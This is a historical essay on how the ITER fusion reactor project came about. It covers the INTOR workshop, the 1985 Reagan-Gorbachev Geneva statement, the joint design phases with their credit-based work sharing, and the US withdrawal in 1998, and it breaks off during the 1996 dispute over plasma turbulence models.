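# How ITER came about: from the 1985 Geneva summit to the 2006 ITER Agreement

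## Why was a fusion reactor on the agenda of the 1985 Geneva summit?

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache, in southern France. Seven members share the work and the cost: China, the European Union (through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community), India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The name originally stood for International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor, and it is also Latin for "the way". The members signed the project's treaty, the ITER Agreement, in Paris on 21 November 2006. Exactly twenty-one years earlier, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had ended their first summit, in Geneva, with a joint statement whose last paragraph called for international cooperation on fusion. American, Soviet, European and Japanese physicists had by then spent seven years on the outline of a joint reactor, but no government was ready to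 build it.

Fusion, which powers the sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. A reactor's fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse into helium and release a neutron. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only when they are extremely hot. The historian Patrick McCray gives a figure of more than 150 million °C for ITER in *A (Con)Fusion of Money and Politics*. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and a tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold it away from the walls of a ring-shaped chamber. Physicists rate a plasma by Q, the fusion power it produces divided by the external heating power. About a fifth of the fusion energy stays in the plasma with the helium nuclei and helps keep it hot, so at Q = 5 the plasma heats itself as strongly as the external heaters do. At ignition it needs no external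 heating, and Q is infinite.

### A field that suited both sides

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain at first kept their fusion research secret, but had declassified it by 1958. The historian Anna Åberg argues in *The ways and means of ITER* (2021) that fusion from then on offered governments a prominent field in which they could cooperate at little short-term risk, because usable results were so far off. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated in *Starpower* (1987), a study for the US Congress, that it would take at least three more decades of research before anyone could demonstrate a prototype commercial reactor. A country that shared its plasma results was not giving away a weapon or a product that a rival could soon sell. McCray adds that fusion improved the image of nuclear technology at a time when people around the world were condemning the superpowers' arsenals.

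Building a machine together, rather than exchanging papers, also required some agreement on what sort of machine to build. There was none until the late 1960s, because research groups in different countries were pursuing different types of reactor. Then Soviet physicists reported a breakthrough with the tokamak. In *The ITER Agreement*, Michael Roberts recalls being one of 60 American fusion scientists who went to a 1968 conference near Novosibirsk, where the first broad international discussion of the tokamak experiments took place. Laboratories elsewhere adopted the Soviet design, and after the oil crisis of the 1970s their governments funded it on a large scale. The United States built the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, Japan built JT-60 at Naka, and the European Community built the Joint European Torus (JET) at Culham in England. All three were running by the mid-1980s.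 The Soviet counterpart, T-15, produced its first plasmas only in December 1988.

JET was also, by Åberg's account, the first fusion hardware that countries built together, and it allowed the European Community to enter a later project as a single party.

Everyone expected the machine after these to be much larger and very expensive. The American programme's budget had grown more than tenfold in the 1970s, but by 1987, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, it was about half its peak after inflation, and the programme could not afford to complete and operate some of the facilities it already had. The budget had fallen because the public had stopped worrying about energy supply and the federal deficit was growing, not because the physics had disappointed anyone. The Department of Energy wanted to establish early in the twenty-first century whether a fusion reactor was technically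 feasible. The Office judged that this would take either much more American money or much closer collaboration with the other programmes.

### INTOR, the reactor that nobody built

By 1985, the leading fusion powers already had a framework for working together. In 1978 the Soviet Union had proposed that they build a large tokamak together under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body in Vienna. The IAEA's own history begins with its Director General's request that year for ideas on speeding up fusion through international work. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since the Soviet proposal was the most ambitious response to that request. The agency's fusion council considered the proposal that summer and recommended a periodic workshop instead of a construction project. The steering committee of the International Tokamak Reactor (INTOR) workshop first met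 in Vienna on 23 November 1978, with members from the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community.

National teams worked on INTOR in their home countries, without a permanent design staff in one place. Masayoshi Sugihara, then a young physicist at Japan's atomic energy institute, recalls in ITER's *INTOR* that the steering group met in Vienna two to four times a year and sent what its members called "homework" to the teams, each of which had its own speciality. The teams brought their results to the next session, where the group discussed them and set the next tasks. Over the following decade, hundreds of scientists and engineers worked on subjects ranging from the blanket in which a reactor would breed its own tritium to the winding of superconducting coils and the heat load on the divertor, the component that removes exhaust from the plasma.

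INTOR was meant to come between the big tokamaks of the 1980s and the first demonstration power plants, and to settle the physics and technology those plants would require. It therefore had to be much like a reactor, including in how it would be maintained. For example, the designers chose a single divertor, at one end of the plasma. Two divertors would have made the magnet system and the particle loads easier to manage, but the second set of collectors and pumps, at the top, would have blocked access to the ring. Andrei Kukushkin, who worked on INTOR at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, told the ITER Organization that ITER's present design figures are not very different from INTOR's.

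McCray attributes the failure to build the reactor to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which ended détente and progress in the negotiations. That explains why construction never began, but the design work continued. The workshop kept meeting, and its summary of the 1981–83 phase, *International tokamak reactor* (1983), describes an improved design concept, a schedule, a test programme and the research still needed to remove uncertainties. It also covers critical issues affecting the machine's feasibility, objectives and cost, which were evidently still under study five years after the first meeting. Kukushkin remembers that about three years in, "things started cycling", and he began to lose faith in the machine.

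INTOR had two other weaknesses that had little to do with Afghanistan. In Kukushkin's view, its organisation kept the people who did the work out of the decisions that defined it. And no participating government depended on the result. One of the recollections that ITER collected describes INTOR as "a kind of safety net" for countries that doubted whether they could afford the next machine alone, and each of them kept its own plans alongside. Physics Today reported in 1980 that a US team at Oak Ridge was designing an Engineering Test Facility with roughly the same objectives as INTOR, and that a group of experts under John Foster had warned against relying too heavily on tokamaks.

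INTOR was a workshop with four parties that came out of the IAEA. A Government of Canada paper (1979), written during the workshop's first phase, attributes it to the Soviet proposal. Some of ITER's own pages instead date INTOR's origin to the meeting of Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev in Washington in June 1973, but this confuses the workshop with the two countries' atomic energy agreement of that year. Roberts, who handled international fusion programmes for the US Department of Energy from 1979 to 2006, credits that agreement with the American-Soviet fusion exchanges of the following years. Those exchanges no doubt helped INTOR, since the physicists on the two sides knew each other by 1978.

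### How the proposal reached Geneva

With East-West relations frozen, the Western countries tried to cooperate on fusion among themselves. At the 1982 Versailles summit, the French president, François Mitterrand, led the other heads of government to adopt an initiative on technology, growth and employment. One of its working groups, which included Roberts, dealt with fusion. Roberts writes that the group produced a Western fusion plan in 1983–84, which led to discussions with the Soviet Union about major facilities for the whole world. Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who had run the Soviet fusion programme since 1973, recalls only that the Western negotiations stalled.

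European fusion managers wanted an energy technology that their industry could one day manufacture and sell. By McCray's account, they suspected the Americans of being more interested in basic plasma science, and Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, reinforced that suspicion. Some American politicians disliked the idea of sharing manufacturing technology with the Soviets, for security reasons, or with the Europeans and Japanese, who were commercial competitors.

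Velikhov saw an opportunity when Gorbachev became General Secretary in March 1985. Much of what follows depends on his recollections, which Alex Petrov (2015) recorded thirty years later in *Evgeny Velikhov*. Gorbachev was to visit Mitterrand in Paris that October, and his advisers were looking for something to offer. The two ideas were a joint particle accelerator on the scale of a supercollider and a joint fusion project, which Velikhov suggested. Shortly before the trip, Velikhov described the fusion idea to Roberts at a restaurant in Vienna. Roberts was sure that nothing would come of it, but Gorbachev liked the proposal and took Velikhov to the meeting, where Mitterrand took up the idea at once.

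The idea reached Washington the same autumn. According to McCray, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed adding fusion to the summit agenda to Secretary of State George Shultz, at Velikhov's suggestion. White House papers from the time confirm that the initiative was Soviet. A briefing for Reagan for the National Security Council meeting of 13 November, in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron November 1985 (4)*, described a proposal by Moscow to co-sponsor "a major international project to build a prototype thermo-nuclear power plant". The leaders endorsed a good deal less than this eight days later.

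Velikhov names Alvin Trivelpiece, who directed the Department of Energy's Office of Energy Research, and Jack Matlock as American allies. Matlock was on the staff of the National Security Council, though Velikhov places him at the State Department. He co-wrote the briefing just quoted, which reports the Soviet proposal without arguing for or against it. Velikhov also counted on an unnamed State Department official who carried papers to Reagan for signature.

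The best-documented opponent was Keyworth. On 14 November, five days before the summit opened, he complained to the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, in a memorandum now in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron November 1985 (5)*. He put the cost of the fusion programme at $3.5 billion and objected that the proposal contradicted the administration's own policy, which set zero-growth budgets for fusion at home and ruled out demonstration projects. He thought it worse that the proposal would serve Soviet strategic interests by further dividing American scientists over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's research programme on defences against nuclear missiles, just when the government was trying to recruit them for it.

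Wounded pride played some part in this. In October Keyworth had proposed his own science initiative for Geneva, under which the two leaders would have let their science advisers choose fields for cooperation. The State Department advised against it, arguing that too little time remained and that Soviet treatment of the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov made a broad new scientific gesture unwise. Matlock agreed with the department on 13 November. The National Security Council was due to discuss bilateral issues the same day, and its papers included the Soviet fusion proposal.

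The Pentagon's opposition is harder to document. Velikhov told Petrov that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was totally against the initiative, and that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary, opposed it even more strongly and asked him outright why the Americans needed Soviet fusion. No written objection by either man accompanies Keyworth's memorandum. Weinberger received a copy of it, and his name is on the participants' list for the meeting of 13 November, so he knew of the proposal and of at least one case against it. Velikhov's story is plausible, but its only source is his own memory of a remark made three decades earlier.

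### What the leaders discussed and what they signed

Reagan and Gorbachev met on 19 and 20 November. The Reagan Library's *Geneva Meeting Memoranda of Conversation* contains nine American records of their talks, covering three private meetings, four plenary sessions and two dinners. None of them mentions fusion, though a line or two of the last is illegible. The two men argued at length about SDI, and also about human rights, Afghanistan and Nicaragua. Gorbachev passed on a forecast by Soviet scientists of a major earthquake in California or Nevada within three years. Scientific cooperation came up only in general terms, alongside culture and sport. The leaders may have discussed fusion in a long private conversation after the fourth plenary session, of which the folder has no record. At dinner that evening they talked for some time about what a joint document should contain, but the record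 of that conversation doesn't mention fusion.

The paragraph on fusion most likely came from their officials. In the State Department's record of that fourth plenary, *Geneva (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 6th Session* (1985), Shultz said that American and Soviet representatives had been trying out joint language since 11:30 that morning. One option he described was to compile everything the two sides had agreed at the summit or in the preparations for it. Gorbachev did not want a mere list of minor agreements, and at dinner he said that no document would be better than an anaemic one. Shultz reported that the drafting was going backwards and that his staff had orders to work through the night. Fusion was a useful item under those conditions because both foreign ministries already knew it and it did not involve missiles or human rights.

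Fusion comes at the very end of the joint statement, after the student exchanges and the sports meetings (Reagan Library, 1985). The two leaders emphasised the "potential importance" of work on controlled fusion for peaceful purposes and advocated "the widest practicable development of international cooperation in obtaining this source of energy". The paragraph does not specify a machine, a partner country, a date or a sum of money, and it omits the "prototype thermo-nuclear power plant" of the Soviet proposal.

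The statement gave no instructions about fusion, but it did make commitments on other subjects. The two governments agreed to open consulates in New York and Kiev simultaneously, and scheduled consultations on the environment for the following year. They were also instructing their agencies to draw up exchange programmes for the leaders to review at their next meeting.

*Magnetic Fusion Research* (1985), a White House fact sheet released in Geneva the same morning, went slightly further than the joint statement. It explained fusion, warned that it might not supply energy until the mid-to-late twenty-first century, and announced that the two countries were consulting others with resources and expertise to contribute. It also addressed technology transfer. Scientists in many nations already understood the basics of fusion devices, it said, and the Soviet Union had built advanced ones itself.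 American and allied participation "in this project" would in any case strictly follow the rules of COCOM, the committee through which Western governments controlled exports of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc. This reads like a reply to objections such as the Pentagon's. The words "this project" also show that the White House had a project in mind, which the joint statement had avoided saying.

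### Did the summit create ITER?

ITER's anniversary account (2025) calls Geneva the "decisive political push" for an effort already under way, but elsewhere says the project began at the summit. Roberts gives an account closer to the second version, in which Velikhov had conceived what became ITER, the two leaders adopted the idea, and the Europeans and Japanese then heard about it. Åberg stresses how much existed before the summit, including an international network of researchers and the start of a joint tokamak project.

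The documents of November 1985 support her view of where the content came from. Velikhov himself said that his proposal built on INTOR. The leaders added no technical or financial decision to it, and the surviving records of their talks contain no discussion of it. The summit produced no major treaties, as the National Security Archive (2005) notes, and people at the time did not see it as a turning point.

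Yet the physicists' preparation had not been enough either. They had met in Vienna since 1978 without getting any government to decide, and Keyworth's memorandum shows that a joint reactor was contrary to American energy policy in the week before the summit. Only someone above the budget and science offices could override that policy, and the joint statement gave officials who wanted the project a sentence the President had endorsed. Reagan used it himself when he reported to Congress, presenting fusion as part of "a long-term effort to build a more stable relationship" (quoted in McCray). So "licensed" is a better word than "created" for what the summit did, though the physicists had tried for years to get such a licence by other means and failed.

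The leaders endorsed the idea at Geneva but provided no money for it. Two years later the American fusion budget was still at about half its former peak, and European scientists suspected that the superpowers' project would never happen. The four parties first met officially to discuss a joint machine in Vienna in 1987.

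## How did four rival programmes design one machine between 1987 and 1998?

The first formal talks on a joint machine took place in Vienna on 15 and 16 March 1987, almost sixteen months after the Geneva statement. Governments spent part of that time disagreeing about who should be involved. According to a European report on an April 1986 visit to Washington, cited by Åberg, the United States opposed a role for the IAEA, and the Soviet Union opposed admitting the European Community as a single party. Both eventually gave way. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, convened the Vienna talks, and on 2 November 1987 he invited Euratom to join the design work alongside Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States. The European Commission (1988) replied for Euratom the following February.

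The IAEA's record of the talks lists a technical working group in September 1987 and a second full meeting in October, which produced terms of reference for a joint conceptual design. The Los Angeles Times' *A Star Is Waiting to Be Born* reported early in 1988 that each side would pay its own costs over a three-year design period. The United States would spend $8 million a year on design and another $8 million a year on supporting research. Once they had a design, the four programmes could build the machine together, separately or in smaller groups, or not at all.

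### Four plans for the next machine

Each of the four programmes already had a team designing its own successor to the big tokamaks of the 1980s. *Project Genesis and Evolution* (Spears, Casci and colleagues, 2026), an insiders' history of ITER, compares early versions of these designs. The usual measure of a tokamak's size is its major radius, the distance from the centre of the ring to the middle of the plasma.

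| Design | Party | Major radius (m) | Fusion power (MW) | Longest inductive pulse (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NET | Europe | 5.18 | 666 | 200 |
| FER | Japan | 4.42 | 407 | 800 |
| TIBER | United States | 3.0 | 312 | 100 |
| OTR | Soviet Union | 6.3 | 574 | 600 |

The last column matters because a tokamak normally drives the current in its plasma by induction, as a transformer does, and can do so only for a limited time. Continuous operation, called steady state, requires other ways of driving the current.

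All four machines were supposed to reach ignition, and all except FER were also to be used to develop blankets for breeding tritium. The teams took very different risks. The American team kept its machine small by pushing the engineering further than European and Japanese engineers thought comfortable. Spears and colleagues suggest it may have done this because it expected a limited budget. The Soviet design, which began as a possible hybrid of fusion and fission, was the largest and seemed the least demanding to engineer.

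These projects competed with ITER for money. In Japan, Åberg writes, ITER became a continuation of the national programme rather than a rival to it. The Americans later planned another machine of their own, BPX, but a task force advising the energy secretary recommended concentrating on ITER, according to papers of the Fusion Energy Advisory Committee (1992).

### Three years at Garching

The joint study, the Conceptual Design Activities (CDA), ran from April 1988 to December 1990. Its Council had two members from each Party and had to decide unanimously. Each Party sent ten people to joint sessions at Garching, near Munich, and kept paying their salaries. Attendance was often higher. Banner and Haubenreich, in *Thermonuclear fusion*, put it at more than 50 scientists and engineers for about six months of each year. A larger number worked on the design in their home countries.

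Because Europe had the site, the other three Parties each provided one chair. John Clarke of the US Department of Energy chaired the Council, Boris Kadomtsev of the Kurchatov Institute chaired the scientific advisory committee, and Ken Tomabechi of Japan's atomic energy research institute chaired the management committee.

The teams had arrived with four computer codes for choosing a machine's dimensions, each with its own assumptions. Together they wrote a much simpler code, with a one-line cost equation, and checked it against all four. By the end of 1988 they had agreed on the main parameters. They found it harder to agree on the magnets and the nuclear design, though according to Spears and colleagues they at least identified the problems.

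The finished design had a major radius of 6 metres. The Parties had given priority to ignition at the smallest possible size, whereas a machine meant mainly for steady-state operation would have had a slimmer ring. The design's planned fusion power was about 1,000 megawatts, twice that of the machine now under construction, according to the ITER Organization's *A chronicle of the early ITER days*.

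Banner and Haubenreich gave the capital cost as about $4.9 billion. In the fuller estimate, which the project kept confidential at the time, the construction items add up to $6.0 billion in 1989 dollars. The difference equals the entry for staff, assembly and other indirect costs, so the public figure probably left these out.

### Credit instead of cash

The next phase, the Engineering Design Activities (EDA), was to produce drawings detailed enough for industry to bid on, and to test prototypes of the difficult components. The prospective Parties expected to spend about $250 million on design and $750 million on research and development. In July 1989 the Council asked a working group to find "ways and means" of sharing this out.

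Under a centralised system, a strong central team would write the contracts, invite bids and choose the best. Europe had built JET this way and considered it more efficient. Under a decentralised system, each Party would do an equal part of the work at home, perhaps even making a quarter of every component's modules. Åberg finds that the other Parties had trouble with Europe's competitive tendering and wanted less money to cross borders. In *Organization of the ITER Project*, a set of slides from the American design centre, Shannon thought a hybrid most likely but still listed open questions, including "how is equity obtained" and who would decide.

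The working group proposed a hybrid. The project's Director would divide the work into packages and propose who should do each, and the Council would approve the allocation. Each Party would carry out its packages as it liked, with its own staff or through contractors. A Home Team in each Party would do that Party's share, and an international staff, the Joint Central Team, would combine the results into one design.

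The four governments signed the six-year EDA Agreement in Washington on 21 July 1992. Its text, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Agreement Among the European Atomic Energy Community, the Government of Japan*, affirms that the Parties are equal in status, contributions and benefits, and requires Home Teams to take "approximately equal shares" of the tasks. To compare work across four economies with very different wages and prices, the project created the ITER Unit of Account (IUA), equal to 1,000 US dollars at January 1989 values.

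Suppose, for example, that the Director wants a prototype magnet part and estimates, with the leader of the Japanese Home Team, that making it will take resources worth $2 million at January 1989 values. They sign a task agreement for 2,000 units, and Japan pays a Japanese manufacturer in yen. Japan earns the same credit whatever the job actually costs, so it bears any overrun and keeps any saving. The agreement allows a correction only when the scope of the task changes, so adding tests estimated at $200,000 would raise the credit to 2,200 units. Japan receives the credit when the Director accepts the finished work. If Europe then earns 2,200 units for a task in Italy, which it pays for in lire, the two have contributed equally without sending each other any money.

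The system gave the teams a reason to dispute every estimate. Home Teams wanted credit for building or upgrading test facilities, whereas the Joint Central Team would credit only the part that ITER needed. A management committee oversaw the allocations. The IAEA reported in 1999 that the committee reviewed new design task agreements individually if they were worth more than 500 units or 2.5 person-years, and only took note of the rest.

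Some money did cross borders, as the Parties paid equal amounts into a Joint Fund for common expenses such as the salaries of the Director and four deputies. *Money talks* (Dulon, 2011) reports that ITER's construction budget also used the design phase's unit of account, at 1,552.24 euros per unit.

### One team in three places

Everyone had assumed that the Joint Central Team would work in one place. The United States offered San Diego, Japan offered Naka and Europe offered Garching. When formal negotiations began in February 1991, none of the three would withdraw, and a comparison of the sites produced no clear winner. The negotiators therefore set up a task force to examine the effects of dividing the team.

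The task force's draft report found that a single site would be best, though two or three would be workable. It warned that a divided team risked weak leadership, poor communication, higher costs and trouble recruiting staff. It also noted that dividing the team would bring closer ties to the host countries' fusion programmes and more visibility there. The list of disadvantages was twice as long as that of advantages, but the delegates' opinions of the risk "varied from small to significant".

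The negotiators chose all three sites anyway. Romano Toschi, who led the European Home Team, had proposed splitting the work among them to end the deadlock, and the Parties had accepted his proposal by July 1991. The Soviet Union had not offered a site, so Moscow became the formal seat of the Council.

Åberg concludes that the reason was diplomatic rather than scientific, although the national laboratories also stood to gain, since a local site helped them justify taking part. The task force's preference for a single site was sound engineering advice, but it did not help the negotiators choose which one. The EDA should have started in January 1991, and the negotiators were losing time.

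According to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Milestones*, Garching was responsible for the components inside the plasma vessel, Naka for the superconducting coils and their supports, and San Diego for safety and coordination. Europhysics News (1992) reported that the sites could begin hiring up to about 180 professionals in total. A Russian headed the San Diego site, a Frenchman Naka and an American Garching. The sites were roughly eight time zones apart. The project tried to develop a system to update documents at all three sites at once, but the software and networks of the time were not good enough, so staff copied the important drawings between the sites once a day.

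### Rebut's redesign and resignation

Paul-Henri Rebut, who had directed JET, became the first Director. He could not start on the design until the Parties had agreed on the machine's purpose, which they did in a working group in autumn 1992. Japan wanted steady-state operation to shape the design and asked for an inductive burn of only 400 seconds. The Americans wanted 3,000 seconds, to test blankets properly, and would have accepted a high Q without ignition. At a meeting in Milan, Japan dropped its condition, the United States accepted ignition, and the group settled on a burn of 1,000 seconds. Spears and colleagues, whose handbook comes from Europe's fusion consortium, consider this largely a victory for the European strategy. The Council also wanted the cost to stay comparable to that of the 1990 design.

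Rebut had about ten months to produce an outline. He doubted that the 1990 design could meet these objectives, so he raised the major radius to 7.7 metres and the fusion power to as much as 2,000 megawatts, about what a small power station would need. At first he also wanted advanced materials, such as vanadium for the structure and helium or liquid metal for cooling. After criticism from the Home Teams, the 1993 outline used steel and water again.

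The Parties had expected to earn credit for research they were already doing, but Rebut's priorities would have required them to stop some of it, including expensive work on radiation damage in stainless steel, and start other work. He had almost no research money of his own to offer in return. He asked the Parties to let the project use about 20 per cent of their research budgets, and they refused. He also wanted a single site and a larger role for companies with experience of big construction projects. The Home Teams, who controlled the money and had much of the expertise, thought they should share in the design decisions. Rebut resigned in 1994.

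His successor, Robert Aymar, came from the French atomic energy commission. At first he kept the machine's dimensions and changed how the teams worked together. The Joint Central Team would take the lead in defining tasks, but the Home Teams gained more say over who did them and over the research programme. Around the time of a design meeting in October 1994, the Home Team Leaders divided $150 million of research credit among themselves. In return, Aymar asked for discipline. He told the Council that every Party must "follow a decision taken in the interest of the project", even when it had proposed something else.

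In 1995 he grouped much of the research into seven large projects. For one, a model of the central magnet coil, all four Parties made superconducting strand, Europe and Russia encased the conductor in American material, and Japan built and ran the test facility. The projects started late, since nobody could begin until every participant had agreed on its role, and sending equipment abroad raised export and tax problems. Spears and colleagues write that once the projects were running, the teams worked together well, helped by national pride.

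Russia, which had taken the Soviet Union's place, could not keep up its share of tasks and staff as its government and research institutes ran short of money. The project had a guideline for inadequate performance, but in practice the other partners worked around the problem. To help make up for Russia's lack of a work site, the Joint Fund supported a design office at the Efremov Institute in St Petersburg, and all three work sites used its designers extensively until 2001. This was a sensible departure from strict equality, and Åberg attributes such tolerance to the trust that fusion scientists had built up over decades.

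### A machine of 8.1 metres

The major radius had reached 8.1 metres by the detailed design of December 1996, although the project's technical advisers had earlier cautioned against exceeding about 7.75 metres.

Åberg argues that the machine grew to satisfy all the Parties' wishes. She cites Aymar, who blamed the demands of the Americans and the Soviets in particular. But the biggest jump, from 6 to 7.7 metres, came under Rebut, before Aymar conceded anything to the Home Teams. Rebut wanted a wider margin for ignition, and he said the larger size followed from the objectives the Parties had given him. Both explanations therefore have some truth in them, and Rebut's is weak evidence against Åberg's because he too traced the size to the Parties.

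Spears and colleagues calculate that the estimate of direct construction costs rose by 85 per cent between 1990 and the final design, while American prices rose by 30 per cent. This was a real increase of roughly 40 per cent, well above what the Council had asked for in 1992. Fusion Program Notes' *ITER Costs* (1996) shows that the Council had heard a similar estimate two years before the design was finished, of $5.85 billion in 1989 dollars, give or take about $0.8 billion.

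After a four-month review, about 80 American scientists and engineers, most of them from outside the project, nevertheless judged the 1996 design a sound basis for negotiating construction, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D*. European and Russian reviews also endorsed its main parameters.

Rebut later complained that the search for compromise had often overridden what the project needed. The decision to split the team supports his complaint, since the task force had warned that this would cause problems with leadership and communication. Åberg argues, in effect, that without compromise there would have been no project to manage, because a Party that saw no benefit for itself could leave. The EDA Agreement supports her argument, since it made each Party's funding subject to that Party's own budget process and let each Party use the finished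 design in its own programme.

Åberg's case is strongest for the three sites, because negotiations over them had stalled. It is weaker for the division of tasks, because JET's partners had accepted central procurement and stayed, although they already belonged to a European community with common institutions and the four ITER Parties did not. Compromise also failed to keep the United States from withdrawing in 1998, though Åberg attributes this mainly to domestic finances and politics.

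Aymar's team delivered the final design report in January 1998, six months before the EDA Agreement was due to expire. The Parties had still not chosen a construction site, and none had committed to building the machine.

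## Why did the United States leave in 1998 and return in 2003?

By the summer of 1998 the four Parties had agreed not to build the machine they had just finished designing. In June, Europhysics News reported that they considered it technically sound and likely to achieve its aims but too expensive, and planned to extend the design phase by three years to look for something cheaper. Europe, Japan and Russia went ahead with this plan. The United States left in stages over more than a year, and for two months in 1998 its officials could not say whether it would stay.

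### A withdrawal in stages

The U.S. Congress had held for several years that American obligations to the project ended with fiscal year 1998, and it repeated this in its final report on the budget for fiscal year 1999, which began in October 1998. The Department of Energy still intended to sign the extension, and in June it asked the legislators who controlled its funding for their consent.

*News on ITER, Brookhaven National Laboratory* (1998), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), describes the letters that followed. On 11 June Joseph McDade, who chaired the House subcommittee for the Energy Department's budget, asked Energy Secretary Federico Peña not to rush into a new agreement. Peña replied on 19 June that staying in was the most cost-effective route to a large fusion experiment, and asked McDade to agree. On 25 June James Sensenbrenner, chairman of the House Science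 Committee, warned in a letter that signing against the appropriators' wishes could hurt the fusion programme and other research. Fusion Program Notes' *ITER Update* (1998) printed his letter in full.

The other Parties signed an amendment to the EDA Agreement, including Russia on 16 June and Japan on 14 July. The amendment, annexed to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 22 June 1998* (1998), only replaced "six years" with "nine years". The United States did not sign, and the agreement lapsed on 21 July.

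This put everyone's work at risk, because under the original terms the collaboration would end unless all four parties signed an extension, according to Physics World's *American hesitation puts ITER in limbo* (1998). The ITER Council met in Vienna the next day and improvised an arrangement under which all four delegations would carry on voluntarily. The American representative said his government had completed every preparation "except the Congressional consultations", according to the official record in Fusion Program Notes' *More on ITER EDA Extension* (1998). Those consultations were going badly. Anne Davies, who ran the department's fusion office, told her advisory committee on 30 July that the House was "not going to let us sign" and that the Senate would not push the House (AIP's *Fusion Advisory Committee Hears About Budget, ITER*, 1998).

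On 22 September, after talks with McDade, the new energy secretary, Bill Richardson, signed a separate declaration. It kept the United States in ITER for one year from 22 July 1998, subject to available funds, and ruled out any commitment to build. Sensenbrenner protested the same day. According to AIP's *ITER* (1998), he accused the Energy Department of breaking a written promise not to sign without Congress, and called ITER a "dead-end project" whose designers had spent ten years and $1 billion on something unaffordable.

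Congress then ensured that American participation would end after that year. It barred the Department of Energy from signing any further extension without written consent from the responsible committees of both houses, and it provided $12.2 million to finish outstanding work and close down the American part of the project. ITER had received over $50 million the year before, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the 1999 budget request classified ITER work differently, as the legislators pointed out. Total funding for American fusion research stayed at roughly $229 million, so Congress was in effect moving money from ITER to the domestic programme.

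The San Diego design centre closed in December 1998, according to the ITER Council's *Final Report of the ITER Engineering Design Activities*, and the remaining American work ended in September 1999. That December the other three Parties began the formal procedure for revalidating the agreement without the United States, according to Yoshikawa's *ITER Management Advisory Committee Meeting in Naka* (1999). American sources therefore usually date the withdrawal to 1998, when Congress decided, while ITER's own history dates it to 1999, when the one-year commitment ran out.

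### How much was too much?

Published estimates for the 1998 machine range from about $6 billion to $10 billion, and most of the spread comes from differences in price year and in which costs are included. The lowest estimate covers only the direct capital cost of components, buildings and assembly, without staff or further research. The IAEA's *Summary of the ITER Final Design Report* (2001) puts this at 5.603 million ITER units of account, or $5.6 billion at January 1989 prices. Using the report's inflation factor, this is $7.8 billion in 2000 dollars.

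Weston Stacey, an American supporter of the project, gave a cost estimate at the top of the range in Issues in Science and Technology in 1997. In 1995 dollars, he counted $6 billion for components, $1.3 billion for buildings and site facilities, $1.16 billion for engineering and management, and $250 million for completing component tests. He raised the $8.7 billion total to about $10 billion to allow for uncertainty. AIP quoted "at least $8 billion" in 1998 without giving a price year or saying what the figure covered.

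The design team maintained that its estimate was consistent with the costs the Parties had first agreed (Shimomura, Aymar and colleagues, in *ITER Overview*). But Congress had cut the US fusion budget by a third in fiscal year 1996, and the United States had reduced its yearly contribution to the design phase from a promised $85 million to $55 million. Officials in Washington had informally suggested paying the same $55 million a year towards construction, about 5 per cent of the cost. An American steering committee thought $120 million a year, a sixth of the cost excluding the site, might secure nearly all the benefits if the other Parties agreed, but this would have taken more than half of the US fusion budget.

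Construction was clearly beyond that budget, but nobody was asking Congress to pay for construction in 1998. Besides design staff, the three-year extension needed new technology research estimated at $175 million in 1989 prices. An equal quarter share of the research would have cost the United States about $15 million a year. The reactor's price explains why Congress did not want to be drawn further in, but it explains less well why Congress refused three more years of design work meant to lower that price. Doubts about the kind of machine also contributed to that refusal.

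### Doubts about the tokamak

House appropriators wrote in 1998 that they continued "to question whether the tokamak is the most promising technology". Senate appropriators wanted the Department of Energy to compare all fusion technologies before committing to another large magnetic machine. In the final budget report, appropriators complained that the department favoured tokamaks at the expense of other approaches, and they asked for more money for university experiments and alternative ways of confining a plasma.

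Stacey had answered this argument the year before. He wrote that the alternatives looked cheap because they were at least 20 years behind, and a leading experiment costs less in a less developed field. The United States had closed its largest tokamak, TFTR, in 1997, and he estimated that a new one that advanced the field would cost at least $1 billion. In his view, that made ITER the only affordable way to stay in the main line of research. His reasoning holds if the tokamak is the main line, but the appropriators doubted that it was.

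In January 1996, a presidential advisory panel proposed a compromise, a less ambitious experiment with copper magnets instead of superconducting ones, at about half of ITER's cost. American engineers who studied the idea found that the machine would gather plasma data very slowly and test none of the nuclear technology. The other Parties informally rejected the proposal, and it caused serious friction among them.

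### The turbulence calculations

In December 1996 the dispute turned to whether ITER would work. William Dorland and Michael Kotschenreuther, of the University of Texas, had developed a model of the turbulence that carries heat out of a tokamak plasma. Designers normally estimate this loss by extrapolating from measurements on existing machines. Dorland and Kotschenreuther calculated it from basic physics, at least for the inner part of the plasma. They concluded that ITER would lose heat too fast to ignite and might produce no more than a few times the power its heaters supplied.

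They had been telling ITER's scientists this since March 1995. The public heard about it when *Science* ran the story under the headline "Turbulence May Sink Titanic Reactor", and CNN and the Associated Press covered it too. Fusion Program Notes' *Media Event* (1996) collected the reactions. Marshall Rosenbluth, ITER's chief scientist, called the theory "a remarkable intellectual achievement". Davies was still fairly confident of ignition. J. G. Cordey, who chaired ITER's expert group on confinement, considered the model's fit to experimental data "statistically questionable". David Baldwin of General Atomics objected that it left out the heat lost by electrons and gave wrong results near the plasma's edge.

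Fusion Power Associates' *FPA Letter to Science* (1996) added that Cordey's group had tested the model that October and found that it "performed no better than any of the other models", which predicted adequate performance. Fusion Power Associates promotes fusion research, and its defence is weaker than it sounds, because if the models fit the existing experiments about equally well but disagree about ITER, those experiments cannot settle which model is right.

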